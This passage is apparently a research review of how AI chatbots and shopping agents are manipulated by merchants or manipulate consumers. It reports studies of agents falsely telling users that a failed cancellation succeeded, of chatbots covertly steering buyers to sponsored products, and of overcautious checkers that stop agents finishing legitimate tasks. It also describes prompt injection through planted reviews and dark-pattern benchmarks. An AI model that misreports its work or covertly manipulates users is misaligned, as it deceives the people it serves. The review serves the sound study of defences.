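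Salvi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on buying. They asked 2,012 US eBook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five models. They randomly designated a fifth of the books on offer as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

The detection score in the table shows what share of the books a participant named as promoted were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

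| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

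Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no significant difference by itself, but telling the chatbot to persuade had a large effect, which was similar for all five models. Only 22% of people who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, compared with 15% when the chatbot tried to hide its persuasion. Hidden persuasion was less effective than open persuasion, but still much more effective than ordinary placement.

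The chatbots often promoted sponsored books by making the others sound worse, either adding caveats or describing them flatly. Both tactics were stronger predictors of people choosing a sponsored book than anything the chatbots said in its favour. The chatbots rarely invented information. They chose their own tactics in each conversation, so the link between tactics and choices is a correlation.

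The experiment covered one session and one cheap kind of product, and participants expected to receive the book for free. Someone spending $900 on a laptop might check more carefully. But a real advertiser could match products to buyers instead of sponsoring them at random, which might make the persuasion stronger.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 participants discuss either hypothetical purchases or emotional dilemmas with an AI assistant. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. In the purchase scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 28% of cases after talking to a neutral assistant, and in 61% after talking to one with a hidden aim. (The paper's abstract gives 36% and 62%.) Giving the assistant a list of psychological tactics as well made little difference, with a rate of 60%.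 A merchant may therefore need to give a chatbot only an aim, without specifying tactics.

Most participants still found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the purchases, 13% of those whose assistant had only a hidden aim mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% of those whose assistant also had the tactics. The researchers had not asked about motives, so more people may have been suspicious. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and Calvano, 2024) had already reported that a chatbot could shift consumers' choices without their noticing.

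### Whether a label helps

In the book experiment, the warning and labels roughly doubled the detection score but lowered sponsored choices by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This doesn't rule out a useful effect, since a rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests the true change could be anywhere from a 12-point reduction to a one-point increase. The comparison is also limited because the labelled and unlabelled groups took part about two weeks apart. Even with a 12-point reduction, the persuasive chatbot would still produce a far higher rate of sponsored choices than the search page.

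Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the sponsorship labels but did not become more skeptical of the chatbot's arguments. The chatbot argued just as hard when the labels were shown, and occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. A shopper can skip a labelled result on a search page, but in a conversation the same chatbot also describes all the alternatives, and its faint praise for them is not labelled.

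Other evidence on disclosure is limited. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected 18,576 human judgments about where to place ads in chatbot answers, under two disclosure conditions, and notes that researchers have done little systematic work on disclosure. Changing the chatbot's answers, as Maier and colleagues did with their comparison table, may help more than labelling them, but their tests did not include human shoppers.

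### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Consumer law has its own tests for undue pressure, but researchers also need a way to tell persuasion from manipulation. Sabour and colleagues rely mainly on openness. They define persuasion as guiding people transparently with arguments, and manipulation as covertly serving a hidden aim, often by exploiting biases or emotions. The book experiment shows a weakness in this approach, because a label would reclassify manipulation as persuasion even though the chatbot used almost the same tactics and moved choices by a similar amount with or without it.

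Another approach is to test whether people stand by their choices. Salvi and colleagues let participants swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points in the persuasion groups. The researchers conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. The evidence for this is weak, because most people in every group preferred the dollar, and nobody could exchange their book for one that the chatbot had played down.

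Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques separately from whether people's beliefs or behaviour change. In the cancellation example, the half-price offer may change the customer's mind and still be honest, while the invented account review is manipulative even if the customer sees through it.

A useful test is whether the influence depends on the customer being misinformed or worn down. The florist's discount would work on a fully informed customer, but the fake review would not, and repeated questions work by tiring people out. Caveats are harder to judge because a good adviser gives them too. In the book experiment, though, sponsors were assigned to books at random, and the chatbots gave caveats far more often about the unsponsored ones, so the difference can't have reflected the quality of the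 books.

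## How merchants' web pages mislead a consumer's agent

When a consumer sends an agent to buy flowers, the florist's page can lead the agent to submit the wrong order without persuading anyone, perhaps with just a pre-ticked box.

### How an agent reads a page

Software captures the web page for an agent's language model before the model chooses its first action, and again after each action. According to Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, the capture can be a screenshot, the page's underlying code, or an accessibility tree, which is the simplified outline that browsers produce for screen readers. The model chooses each action based on the capture and the user's request.

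A preticked box takes effect unless the agent unticks it. The agent can place an order without unticking premium delivery, so it has no reason to untick the box unless it notices the charge and infers that the user wouldn't want it.

A fake review count works because the agent relies on the page for its facts. If the user asks for "the best bouquet", the agent has to judge quality from what the florist displays, and it usually can't check whether 4,000 people really praised the roses. An obstructive pop-up blocks the next step and offers a large "Join now" button beside a tiny cross. Both close the pop-up, so an agent trying to finish the order may click "Join now".

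Cuvin and colleagues read the written reasoning of agents that fell for dark patterns and found three common errors. Some agents overlooked the trick, for example by leaving an unrequested donation in the basket. Others believed it, including one that compared two air fryers that both cost $882.90 and chose the one the page described as reduced from $1,669.99. Still others recognised the trick but chose the wrong answer. When a site asked whether the user opposed not allowing it to share their data, one agent recognised the double negative as deceptive and worked out that "oppose not allowing" means "allow", but still chose "yes", which permitted the sharing.

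### What DECEPTICON found

Cuvin and colleagues built DECEPTICON to measure how often dark patterns mislead agents. It has 700 tasks, 600 on websites that AI models generated and 100 on saved copies of real websites. Each task combines a goal that software can check, such as buying a bouquet for under $30, with a dark pattern that the agent could avoid. The tasks on generated websites also have control pages without the dark pattern.

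The researchers ran four models in the same simple agent program and tested two ready-made agents, Magnitude with Claude Sonnet 4 and Browser-Use with OpenAI's o3. Each agent tried each task ten times, with up to 15 steps per attempt. The researchers also gave 200 participants the same instructions and pages, without warning them about dark patterns.

| Who did the tasks | Dark pattern worked, generated sites | Dark pattern worked, real sites | Completed the task, generated sites |
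|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.5% | 71.4% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 68.0% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.0% | 66.8% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 69.9% | 26.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Magnitude) | 68.3% | 67.5% | 20.8% |
| o3 (Browser-Use) | 59.6% | 55.0% | 36.5% |
| People | 31.0% | 33.4% | 81.0% |

On the control pages, where the agents did the same shopping without dark patterns, every agent completed at least 98.7% of the tasks, and none ended up with the outcome the dark pattern was designed to produce. The dark patterns therefore caused the failures.

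The gap between agents and people varied a lot by category. These figures are for the generated sites:

| Category | Worked on agents (lowest to highest) | Worked on people |
|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | 86–100% | 44% |
| Social proof | 60–94% | 18% |
| Urgency | 50–88% | 23% |
| Sneaking | 50–86% | 55% |
| Forced action | 46–72% | 34% |
| Misdirection | 47–66% | 23% |

The gap between agents and people was widest for social proof. Most people ignored notices about what other shoppers were buying, while agents tended to treat them as evidence. The gap was narrowest for sneaking, where the o3 agent did slightly better than people. If the florist adds a vase to the basket, a shopper who delegates to a good agent may be no worse off than one who shops alone, because people also miss things that happen without a click.

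### Whether the comparison with people is fair

The method for generating the tasks could have favoured people. An AI model wrote each dark pattern, an agent attempted the task, and the system could use the record of that attempt to make the next version harder. After many rounds, it would produce traps that exploit weaknesses specific to agents, so people would do better than agents.

Cuvin and colleagues ran only one round so that the system would never rewrite a trap in response to an agent's behaviour. Human checkers then rejected almost 70% of the candidates as faulty, unsolvable or repetitive. The designs also came from published examples of dark patterns aimed at people.

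The real websites are a useful check because their designers had human customers in mind. Dark patterns there still worked on agents 55% to 71% of the time, compared with 33% for people, so the generation method can't account for most of the gap. But the real sites have no control version, so some of the agents' failures might have other causes. Of the 100 tasks, 45 involve sneaking, but only four involve urgency and five involve obstruction, which is too few to compare categories.

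The study may also underestimate how well people protect themselves. Participants earned $15 an hour, spent just under two minutes on each task, and weren't spending their own money. Someone paying for a real bouquet might check the total more carefully, which would widen the gap.

### Why another study found 41%

In October 2025, Ersoy and colleagues reported that dark patterns, tested one at a time, worked on agents 41% of the time. They built an online shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal, with 14 dark patterns that they could switch on and off. Six agents, all using GPT-4o, attempted 88 combinations of a task and a dark pattern, three times each.

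Susceptibility varied widely among the agents. Dark patterns worked on Skyvern 72% of the time and on BrowserUse 69%, but only 15% on WebArena and 12% on Agent-E. Without dark patterns, BrowserUse completed 76% of its tasks and WebArena only 31%. The rates for the two most susceptible agents were close to those in DECEPTICON, and the weaker agents brought the average down. The sites and tasks also differed, so the two averages aren't directly comparable.

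The weaker agents mostly avoided dark patterns by failing the task early rather than by resisting them. The researchers watched 50 recordings in which one of these agents failed the task but avoided the dark pattern. In most of them, the agent got stuck in a loop or gave up before the dark pattern could work. For example, an agent that never reaches the checkout can't pay for a warranty that the shop has added to the basket without asking.

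Testing one dark pattern at a time may also understate the problem on real sites, which often use several. BrowserUse ignored a political advertisement when it was the only dark pattern on a news site, but clicked its "donate now" button when three obstructive pop-ups were also active. It could click on things behind a pop-up without closing it, and it seemed to lose track of what it was doing. This is a single case, but the researchers also found that agents completed fewer tasks as the number of dark patterns grew.

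### Whether more capable models are easier to mislead

Cuvin and colleagues conclude that larger models and longer reasoning make agents more vulnerable to dark patterns. They tested four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, and the patterns' success rate rose from 44% for the smallest (38.5% in the paper's main text) to 74% for the largest. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate rose from about 38% with a limit of 256 reasoning tokens (roughly 200 words) to 71% with a limit of 16,384.

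One of the Gemini tasks shows how extra reasoning might do harm. The user wanted the best air fryer, and a pop-up urged the agent to buy "Air Fryer B" before it was gone forever. With the short reasoning limit, the model dismissed the pop-up as "classic marketing" and later chose a different product. With the long limit, the model also closed the pop-up, but later reconsidered its message, reasoned that it "could be a clue that it's a worthwhile product", and bought Air Fryer B.

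However, the smallest Qwen model completed only 12% of its tasks, and in at least 44% of attempts it neither completed the task nor triggered the dark pattern. A fairer comparison would count only attempts that reached at least one of those outcomes. The published rates don't show how often both occurred in the same attempt, so they give only a minimum for how often the dark pattern worked among these attempts. That minimum is 79% for the smallest Qwen model and 74% for the largest. For Gemini, it is 70% with the shortest reasoning limit, 60% with the middle one and 73% with the longest. The true rates may still rise with capability, but much of the reported increase could come from better models getting far enough to encounter the dark pattern.

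Other results in the same study also count against a general rule. Dark patterns succeeded against o3 at roughly the same rate at low, medium and high reasoning effort (67%, 68% and 70%). GPT-5 was less susceptible than the older GPT-4o in the main test.

Results from newer models suggest the opposite. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine simulated marketplaces and gave agents requests with exactly one best answer, such as the cheapest laptop that meets certain requirements. Each marketplace had a neutral version and a steering version, which used eight tactics to influence the agent, including sponsored placement, preselected extras and prices that rise later in the purchase. Across five model families, agents bought the best product 79% of the time in the neutral version and 17% in the steering version. All the information in the steering version was true, so the experiment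 covers milder designs than DECEPTICON's fake claims and isn't a direct replication.

In the steering version of the general shop, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never bought the best product. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 bought it 12% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 52%. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 90%. This measure makes weak models look worse than they are, because an agent that gets lost counts as a failure. But getting lost can't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol improved with more reasoning, because in the neutral shop it bought the best product every time even at low effort.

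*SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on booking tasks and also found that larger models generally did better. It scored them on whether they chose the right option, protected the user's data, asked for permission when necessary and reported truthfully. The success rate ranged from 2% for the smallest model to 82% for Gemma 4 31B. That score covers more than resistance to manipulation, so it doesn't directly contradict DECEPTICON. But together with the results for GPT-5.6, it suggests that smarter agents aren't always easier to trick.

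### What newer agents still miss

The wording of the request may affect which tricks work. In DECEPTICON, social proof was among the most effective categories. In CAVEAT, switching on only scarcity and social proof cues reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's performance by less than two percentage points. In Liu's tests, urgency banners raised bookings of the promoted option only from 11% to 14%. CAVEAT and Liu's tests both gave the agent a definite rule, such as taking the cheapest option that meets the requirements. A request for "the best air fryer" leaves the agent more room to treat a popularity notice as evidence. None of the researchers varied the rule to test this, and the studies also used different models and page designs.

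A definite rule doesn't help if the agent stops looking too soon. Li and colleagues also set GPT-5.6 Sol five tasks in a catalogue of 2,112 products on 88 pages. At high reasoning effort, it found the best product in 90% of attempts in the neutral shop. In the steering version, it stopped on the first page in all 50 attempts and never found the best product.

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) tested how five models respond to deceptive page elements in 45 shopping tasks. They counted only attempts that reached the deceptive element, so weak agents didn't look safe just because they failed to get that far. They tried both a one-line warning that websites may be untrustworthy and a detailed list of safety rules. The table shows how often two of the models took an unsafe action.

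| Deceptive element | GPT-5.1, short warning | GPT-5.1, detailed rules | Claude Sonnet 4.5, short warning | Claude Sonnet 4.5, detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotional pop-up | 0% | 0% | 62% | 41% |
| Pop-up tailored to the request | 2% | 0% | 100% | 89% |
| Item added to the basket | 100% | 11% | 100% | 27% |
| Total raised by 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

GPT-5.1 had become good at ignoring pop-ups, but it still missed changes to the order. Its rules required it to check that the total matched the item prices plus shipping and taxes, yet it paid inflated totals. It caught the overcharge more often when the total was 1.5 or 2 times the correct amount, so a merchant that wants to avoid detection would add a small charge.

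Preticked extras still mislead some newer models, though less often. In Liu's tests, agents bought an unwanted extra in 11% of bookings when the page had preselected it, and never when it hadn't. But when the user wanted the extra, preselecting it reduced the share of agents that left it out from 40% to 22%. An agent that unticked every box would therefore miss some extras that users wanted.

Forms that asked for too much information had a larger effect. When a form included two "recommended" fields that the service didn't need, the agent sent an unnecessary detail in 58% of attempts, up from 2%, even though it had instructions to share only what the service needed. A person might recognise that a florist doesn't need to know their income, but the form presents that optional question to the agent like any other field.

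Merchants or other users can also write text specifically for agents, a technique called prompt injection. Liu planted reviews that addressed AI assistants directly. When a review asked for two of the user's personal details, at least one reached the booking service in 41% of attempts, compared with 0.7% without the review. This differs from an ordinary dark pattern because a human reader would find the review odd rather than persuasive.

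None of these experiments includes the leading models of late 2026. The newest models in CAVEAT date from July, and Liu tested only open-weight models, with extended reasoning switched off or set low. The rates may have changed, especially for pop-ups and other visible tricks, where GPT-5.1 had already improved.

### Whether warnings help

The easiest defence is to warn the agent in its instructions. Cuvin and colleagues gave four agents definitions and examples of dark patterns and told them to avoid these designs. The dark patterns' average success rate fell from 75% to 63%. The warning helped most with urgency and social proof, which are easy to see, and less with misdirection. One warned agent still clicked a button labelled "TLDR: ACCEPT", reasoning that nobody reads the terms and conditions.

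More specific warnings work better, but only if they describe the trick the shop uses. When Ersoy and colleagues named the exact dark pattern on the page and explained how to avoid it, susceptibility fell by about 32%, to 43%. They tested this in only two scenarios, and real agents rarely know in advance which trick a shop will use.

Detailed rules can also stop an agent from finishing its task. In the test with items added to the basket, GPT-5.1 completed 53% of tasks with the short warning and only 9% with the detailed rules. It sometimes removed the unwanted item and carried on, but the low completion rate suggests that it more often gave up. Shi and colleagues didn't test agents without a warning, so their experiment can't show what effect the short warning had.

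### Whether a second check works better

Another defence adds a second model to look for dark patterns and tell the agent what to avoid. In DECEPTICON, this cut the dark patterns' average success rate by 28.6 percentage points, from about 75% to 46%. But the researchers assumed that the second model always identified the category correctly, and they gave the agent advice written for that category. When they tested detection separately, models spotted the dark pattern at some point in only 63% to 73% of tasks, so a working version would probably be less effective.

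In *Don't Click That*, Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to check each click before the agent makes it. The model receives the page, the task and the location of the proposed click, and blocks clicks it classifies as deceptive or useless. During training, the penalty for approving a deceptive click was ten times the basic penalty for blocking a legitimate one. A second stage turned the model's past mistakes into written guidance.

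The researchers report that this reduced susceptibility by 53.8%. The effect was clearest for UI-TARS, a small agent that clicked on deceptive elements in 23.5% of tasks without a checker. With the better checker, that fell to 1.5%, and the agent completed 58% of tasks instead of 43.5%. With a smaller checker, it made no deceptive clicks but completed only 35.5% of tasks, so an overcautious checker can make an agent less useful. The other two agents completed fewer than 10% of tasks without a checker and rarely fell for the traps, so their results are weak evidence of whether the defence would protect a strong agent. The test also used annotated screenshots, which don't capture a trap that unfolds over a whole purchase.

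Li and colleagues got larger gains by changing how the agent decides. Before browsing, their system turns the user's request into a fixed list of requirements. Before buying, the agent can call a tool that makes it justify ending its search and check whether a missing fact could change its choice. On the five tasks with 2,112 products, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from zero to 80%. Putting the same advice in the instructions raised it only to 13%, even though the agent also spent much longer on the task. The tool without the list raised it to 67%.

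In the general shop, the method made each run take 2.6 times as long, and a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, succeeded only 4% of the time with it. The researchers also designed the method after studying failures in the same simulated shop. In a check on a lodging site, GPT-5.6 Terra's success rate rose from 17% to 50% with the method, but the check covered only four tasks.

Liu tried a filter that hid promotional labels, banners, reviews and optional form fields from the agent. This cut one model's unnecessary data sharing from 9% of attempts to 0.3%, but raised overall success by only four or five points in the two models tested. A checklist in the agent's instructions raised overall success by five to nine points. Neither made the agent reliably ask for permission when the user had told it to, and hiding every review would also remove useful information.

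The user's instructions can make a large difference. Liu tested cancellation pages that offered a discount or a pause before letting the agent finish. No agent accepted such an offer in 1,343 attempts when the user had ruled them out in advance. When the user had only asked to cancel, agents accepted one 168 times, nearly all of them from three of the 17 models. Those models apparently didn't treat a request to cancel as a refusal of a discount or pause.

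Even when given a clear instruction, an agent may falsely report success. The agent failed to cancel in 440 attempts on these pages, and in 184 of those it told the user that it had succeeded. The florist could then keep charging $30 a month to someone who believes the subscription has ended and has no reason to check until the next payment appears.

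## How agents narrow and skew choice without deception

An agent can choose badly even when no merchant pays its provider and every page it reads is accurate. Suppose online shops offer a thousand kettles. The agent searches a few shops, opens some of the results and presents one to three kettles. The consumer wants the agent to narrow the options, but it may drop a kettle for a reason the consumer wouldn't care about, such as the kettle's place on the page.

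### How options disappear

A short list gives its first item a large advantage. Citation Labs' *The Funnels New Gatekeeper* (2026) reports that 74% of participants who used Google's AI Mode, which writes an answer to a search, chose the item it ranked first. They also saw fewer brands than in ordinary search. A marketing agency produced the study, and participants may have chosen the top item because the ranking was good.

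An agent may also favour some shops over others. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and research papers. They compared items from different websites that met the same requirements, and rotated each list so that every item appeared once in every position. All 12 models favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target. Ten favoured Booking.com, while six avoided Expedia.

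These preferences could outweigh the user's request. The researchers looked at pairs where the agent selected only one item and one item met one more requirement than the other. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, agents typically chose the worse item 68% of the time. With the sites reversed, they did so 2% of the time.

Agents selected the same item more often when the researchers relabelled it as coming from a favoured site, so the name alone affected the choice. Preferring a familiar shop can be reasonable, since it may handle deliveries and returns better than the listing shows. Supplying missing information about the items reduced the preference, as did a prompt that countered preconceptions about the sites.

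### Why the first offer wins

At Microsoft, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market where consumers' agents search for businesses, message the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. In one version, 100 customers order from 300 Mexican restaurants. Each customer wants one to three dishes and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating. The researchers scored each purchase like this:

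customer's gain = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the restaurant meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the dishes. If the dishes cost $20 on average, a customer who pays $18 at a suitable restaurant gains $22. A customer who needs outdoor seating and pays $15 at a restaurant without it loses $15. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses across all customers, and it is highest when everyone buys from the cheapest restaurant that meets all their requirements.

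GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the optimum when each agent received the three best-matching restaurants from the market. Agents did worse when they had to write their own searches and page through the results, but the leading models still did better than a rule that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes.

The models made worse choices when they saw more restaurants. Raising the number of search results from three to 100 reduced welfare by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small share of the restaurants, no matter how many they saw. The scoring makes these losses look severe, because a single missing amenity turns a gain into a loss.

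The agents also tended to accept the first offer without waiting to compare others, doing so 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market. Even GPT-4.1, which showed the weakest bias, chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time in a market for building contractors. A restaurant could therefore gain more by replying quickly than by improving its food or cutting its prices. The order of search results mattered much less than the order of offers, since the leading models chose almost evenly among three identical businesses. Bansal and colleagues did not report how much customers lost by accepting early, and taking the first acceptable offer is sensible when later ones are likely to be similar.

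### What sways an agent on a shop's page

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured how position, price and labels affect an agent's choice. They built a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four, and asked agents to buy a good one for someone with no particular requirements. The products ranged from staplers to washing machines.

In each trial, the researchers shuffled the products and randomly changed their prices, ratings and review counts. They also gave randomly chosen products a "Sponsored" tag, an "Overall Pick" endorsement from the shop, or a notice that only a few remained. Because these features were random, a product's underlying quality can't explain their effects.

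For a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time, the table shows the chance of selection after each change, calculated from the study's fitted model.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from the bottom row to the top | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Gains an "Overall Pick" tag | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Number of reviews doubles | 13% | 16% | 14% |
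| Price falls by 10% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Gains a "Sponsored" tag | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| Gains a low-stock notice | 9% | 9% | 7% |

Moving a product to the top row increased its sales more than a 10% discount did in all three models. For Claude Sonnet 4, a product in the top row could cost about twice as much as the same product lower down and sell equally well. That figure is partly an extrapolation, because the randomised prices rarely doubled. The "Sponsored" tag slightly reduced a product's sales, but a merchant could still gain by paying for a sponsored place in the top row.

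A product's position in a list matters more when an agent has little other basis for choosing. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed models two matched products and raised the price of one until the model chose it only half the time. GPT-4o picked the first-listed product in 56% of trials overall, but in about 65% when the wording gave it little reason to prefer either. Being listed first was worth at most 3.2% of the price for models that responded strongly to price, but over 80% for two models that barely responded to it.

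Instructions reduce some biases more than others. When Allouah and colleagues told agents to ignore position, the top row kept its advantage. Position also still mattered when the researchers replaced the page with a plain text list. Telling agents to prioritise price made them far more sensitive to it and nearly removed the effect of the "Overall Pick" tag.

Newer models were better at picking an obvious bargain. When one of eight otherwise identical products was 5% cheaper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to pick it 37% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 2%. But Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick a product with a slightly higher rating 29% of the time. Some models identified the better option but rejected it, for instance by treating a lower price as a display error.

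### Eight identical kettles

A small bias can move many sales when thousands of consumers use the same model. Suppose a shop shows everyone the same page of eight identical kettles at the same price, and 1,000 consumers send the same agent to buy one. Without a position bias, each kettle would sell about 125 units. With one, the share of each kettle is:

share = exp(row effect + column effect) ÷ the sum of that expression over all eight positions

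Allouah and colleagues estimated these effects for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash and for the version that replaced it. Their estimates imply these sales:

| Model and row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preview, top row | 95 | 84 | 154 | 150 |
| Preview, bottom row | 102 | 90 | 165 | 161 |
| Replacement, top row | 158 | 90 | 213 | 181 |
| Replacement, bottom row | 88 | 50 | 118 | 101 |

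With the replacement model, the best-placed kettle sells more than four times as many units as the worst-placed one. The update also shifts sales between merchants who changed nothing. The top-left kettle rises from 95 sales to 158, while the third kettle in the bottom row falls from 165 to 118.

This effect can be reduced if consumers use different models, because the models' biases differ. The same calculation for GPT-4.1 gives the top-left kettle about 370 sales. If half the consumers used GPT-4.1 and half used the newer Gemini, that kettle would sell about 260.

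The kettles in this example are identical and cost the same, so no consumer loses anything. But they do lose when a merchant raises the price of a well-placed kettle, or when a better kettle is badly placed.

Agents also tend to favor the same products, not just the same positions. In the mock shop, they often concentrated their purchases on a few products and never bought some of the others. The Gemini update changed which office lamp sold best and cut one fitness watch's share by 25 percentage points. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) suggests that demand from agents may be unusually uniform because leading models have similar designs and learn from overlapping data.

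If so, consumers who use agents from different providers may still buy mostly from the same sellers. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which three separately trained models settled on the same favourite carrier on the first day. The simulation used only one prompt wording, though, and the carriers could not respond strategically.

Early sales can then reinforce themselves. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, asked agents to recommend unfamiliar songs, sometimes showing them how many earlier agents had recommended each one. Seeing the counts shifted all 13 models away from the choices they made independently, and different songs became popular in different runs. Most models herded more than people had in an earlier music experiment, although GPT-5 came close to the human level when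 the list also ranked songs by popularity. The comparison is rough because the agents read lyrics instead of hearing the songs. A kettle that sells well because of its position could similarly collect more reviews, which would attract more agents.

### How merchants write for agents

Merchants can easily adapt their listings to how agents choose products, a practice called generative engine optimisation. *E-GEO* (2025) tested a one-sentence prompt telling a chatbot to rewrite a product description so that an AI model would rank it higher. Rewrites by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved the product's average ranking, and longer descriptions did not explain the gains.

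Allouah and colleagues tested how rewriting a product's title changes what AI agents buy. They gave GPT-4.1 a screenshot of the mock shop, one product's features and every product's sales, and asked it to improve that product's title without inventing anything. The new titles raised the product's market share by an average of 2.7 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4 was the shopper, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but a few had large effects. One desk pad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 after the rewrite put "Large", "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" near the front of its title.

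Only one merchant rewrote its title in each test. Market shares add up to 100%, so if all eight merchants did the same, their average gain would be zero. They would still have to keep rewriting to avoid falling behind, and start again whenever a provider updated its model.

Buecheler and colleagues measured how much more an AI model would pay for a product because of a single phrase in its description. GPT-4o chose headphones described as a best-seller with over 10,000 customers until they cost about 13% more than a matched pair. It accepted a 22% higher price for a product described with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" over one described with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", although both sentences give the same return rate. This wording had no effect on Llama 3.3 70B. The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers used only six pairs of headphones, but the effect was at least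 as large for coffee machines.

Buecheler and colleagues accept optimisation as long as it is truthful. This standard rules out invented awards and customer numbers, but it allows a merchant to test hundreds of true phrases on a model and keep whichever one supports the highest price.

As with a merchant's chatbot, a stricter test is whether the wording would still work on an agent that understood all the facts. Moving "Waterproof" to the front of a title passes if the agent had overlooked a feature the buyer would value. The sentence about buyers keeping their headphones fails, because an agent that converted one figure into the other would have no reason to pay more. Advertisers have always preferred the flattering version of a fact, so using that sentence once is hardly manipulation. The case for calling it manipulation is much stronger when a merchant knows the words add no information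 and uses them to make agents overpay. Text containing hidden instructions for the agent is an even clearer case.

### Whether people would choose better alone

People also favour products at the top of a page, and few compare a large number of them. An agent with some bias could therefore still be an improvement on shopping alone.

The most direct supporting evidence comes from *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026), which compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with data on real shoppers. The agents searched more extensively than people did, and a low rank did less to reduce their chance of inspecting a product. They were least likely to inspect products in the middle of the list. Position affected their final choice mainly at low reasoning effort, so a provider that saves money by limiting reasoning may make the bias worse.

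Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, reached a less favourable conclusion after giving 17 models and 30 people the same pairs of products. Seeing a product first changed people's choices by a statistically insignificant four percentage points. Only four models showed a significant order effect on these pairs, but for GPT-4.1 Nano it was 89 points. When the researchers matched the products' ratings, 13 models showed a significant order effect, usually favouring the product they saw second. The researchers didn't test people on the matched pairs, so the study doesn't show that agents are more biased than people when products are similarly rated.

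The agents also responded more strongly than people to prices and ratings, which the researchers count as a sign of bias. A consumer who wants a cheap, well-reviewed kettle might welcome this sensitivity. But agents could take a stated preference too far. When told the user had a tight budget, they tended to choose the cheaper product and give little weight to anything else. A consumer who mentions a budget can also say what they won't give up to save money.

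A capable agent may well do better than an unaided shopper on a single purchase. The effect on the market may differ, because human shoppers' habits vary, while copies of one model can repeat the same mistake in every purchase. A merchant that finds a phrase or position the model favours can use it on every copy. Consumers are also less likely to notice when an agent has overlooked options. Someone who buys the first kettle on a page knows they didn't look at the others, but they may assume that an agent recommending one kettle did.

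## What delegation does to the consumer's control

Even an honest and accurate agent can leave a consumer with less control. Suppose a consumer asks an agent to keep the kitchen stocked with coffee. The agent finds two bags of dark roast among the consumer's past orders and infers a preference for it, although the consumer bought it only because it was cheap that month. The agent stores this guess and orders a bag every three weeks. At first it asks for confirmation each time. The consumer taps "yes" without reading, then switches the requests off.

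This consumer no longer knows the alternatives, because the agent buys in the background and they never see the coffees it passed over. They are also less able to check and reverse the decision. The agent's guess is stored in a memory that they rarely open and may not be able to move to another agent. By the time they think about an order, they have usually opened the bag. They routinely approve orders without checking them, which still leaves a record of consent. They also stop forming preferences through their own comparisons. They never taste a light roast, and the agent can treat every bag they keep as further evidence that its guess was right.

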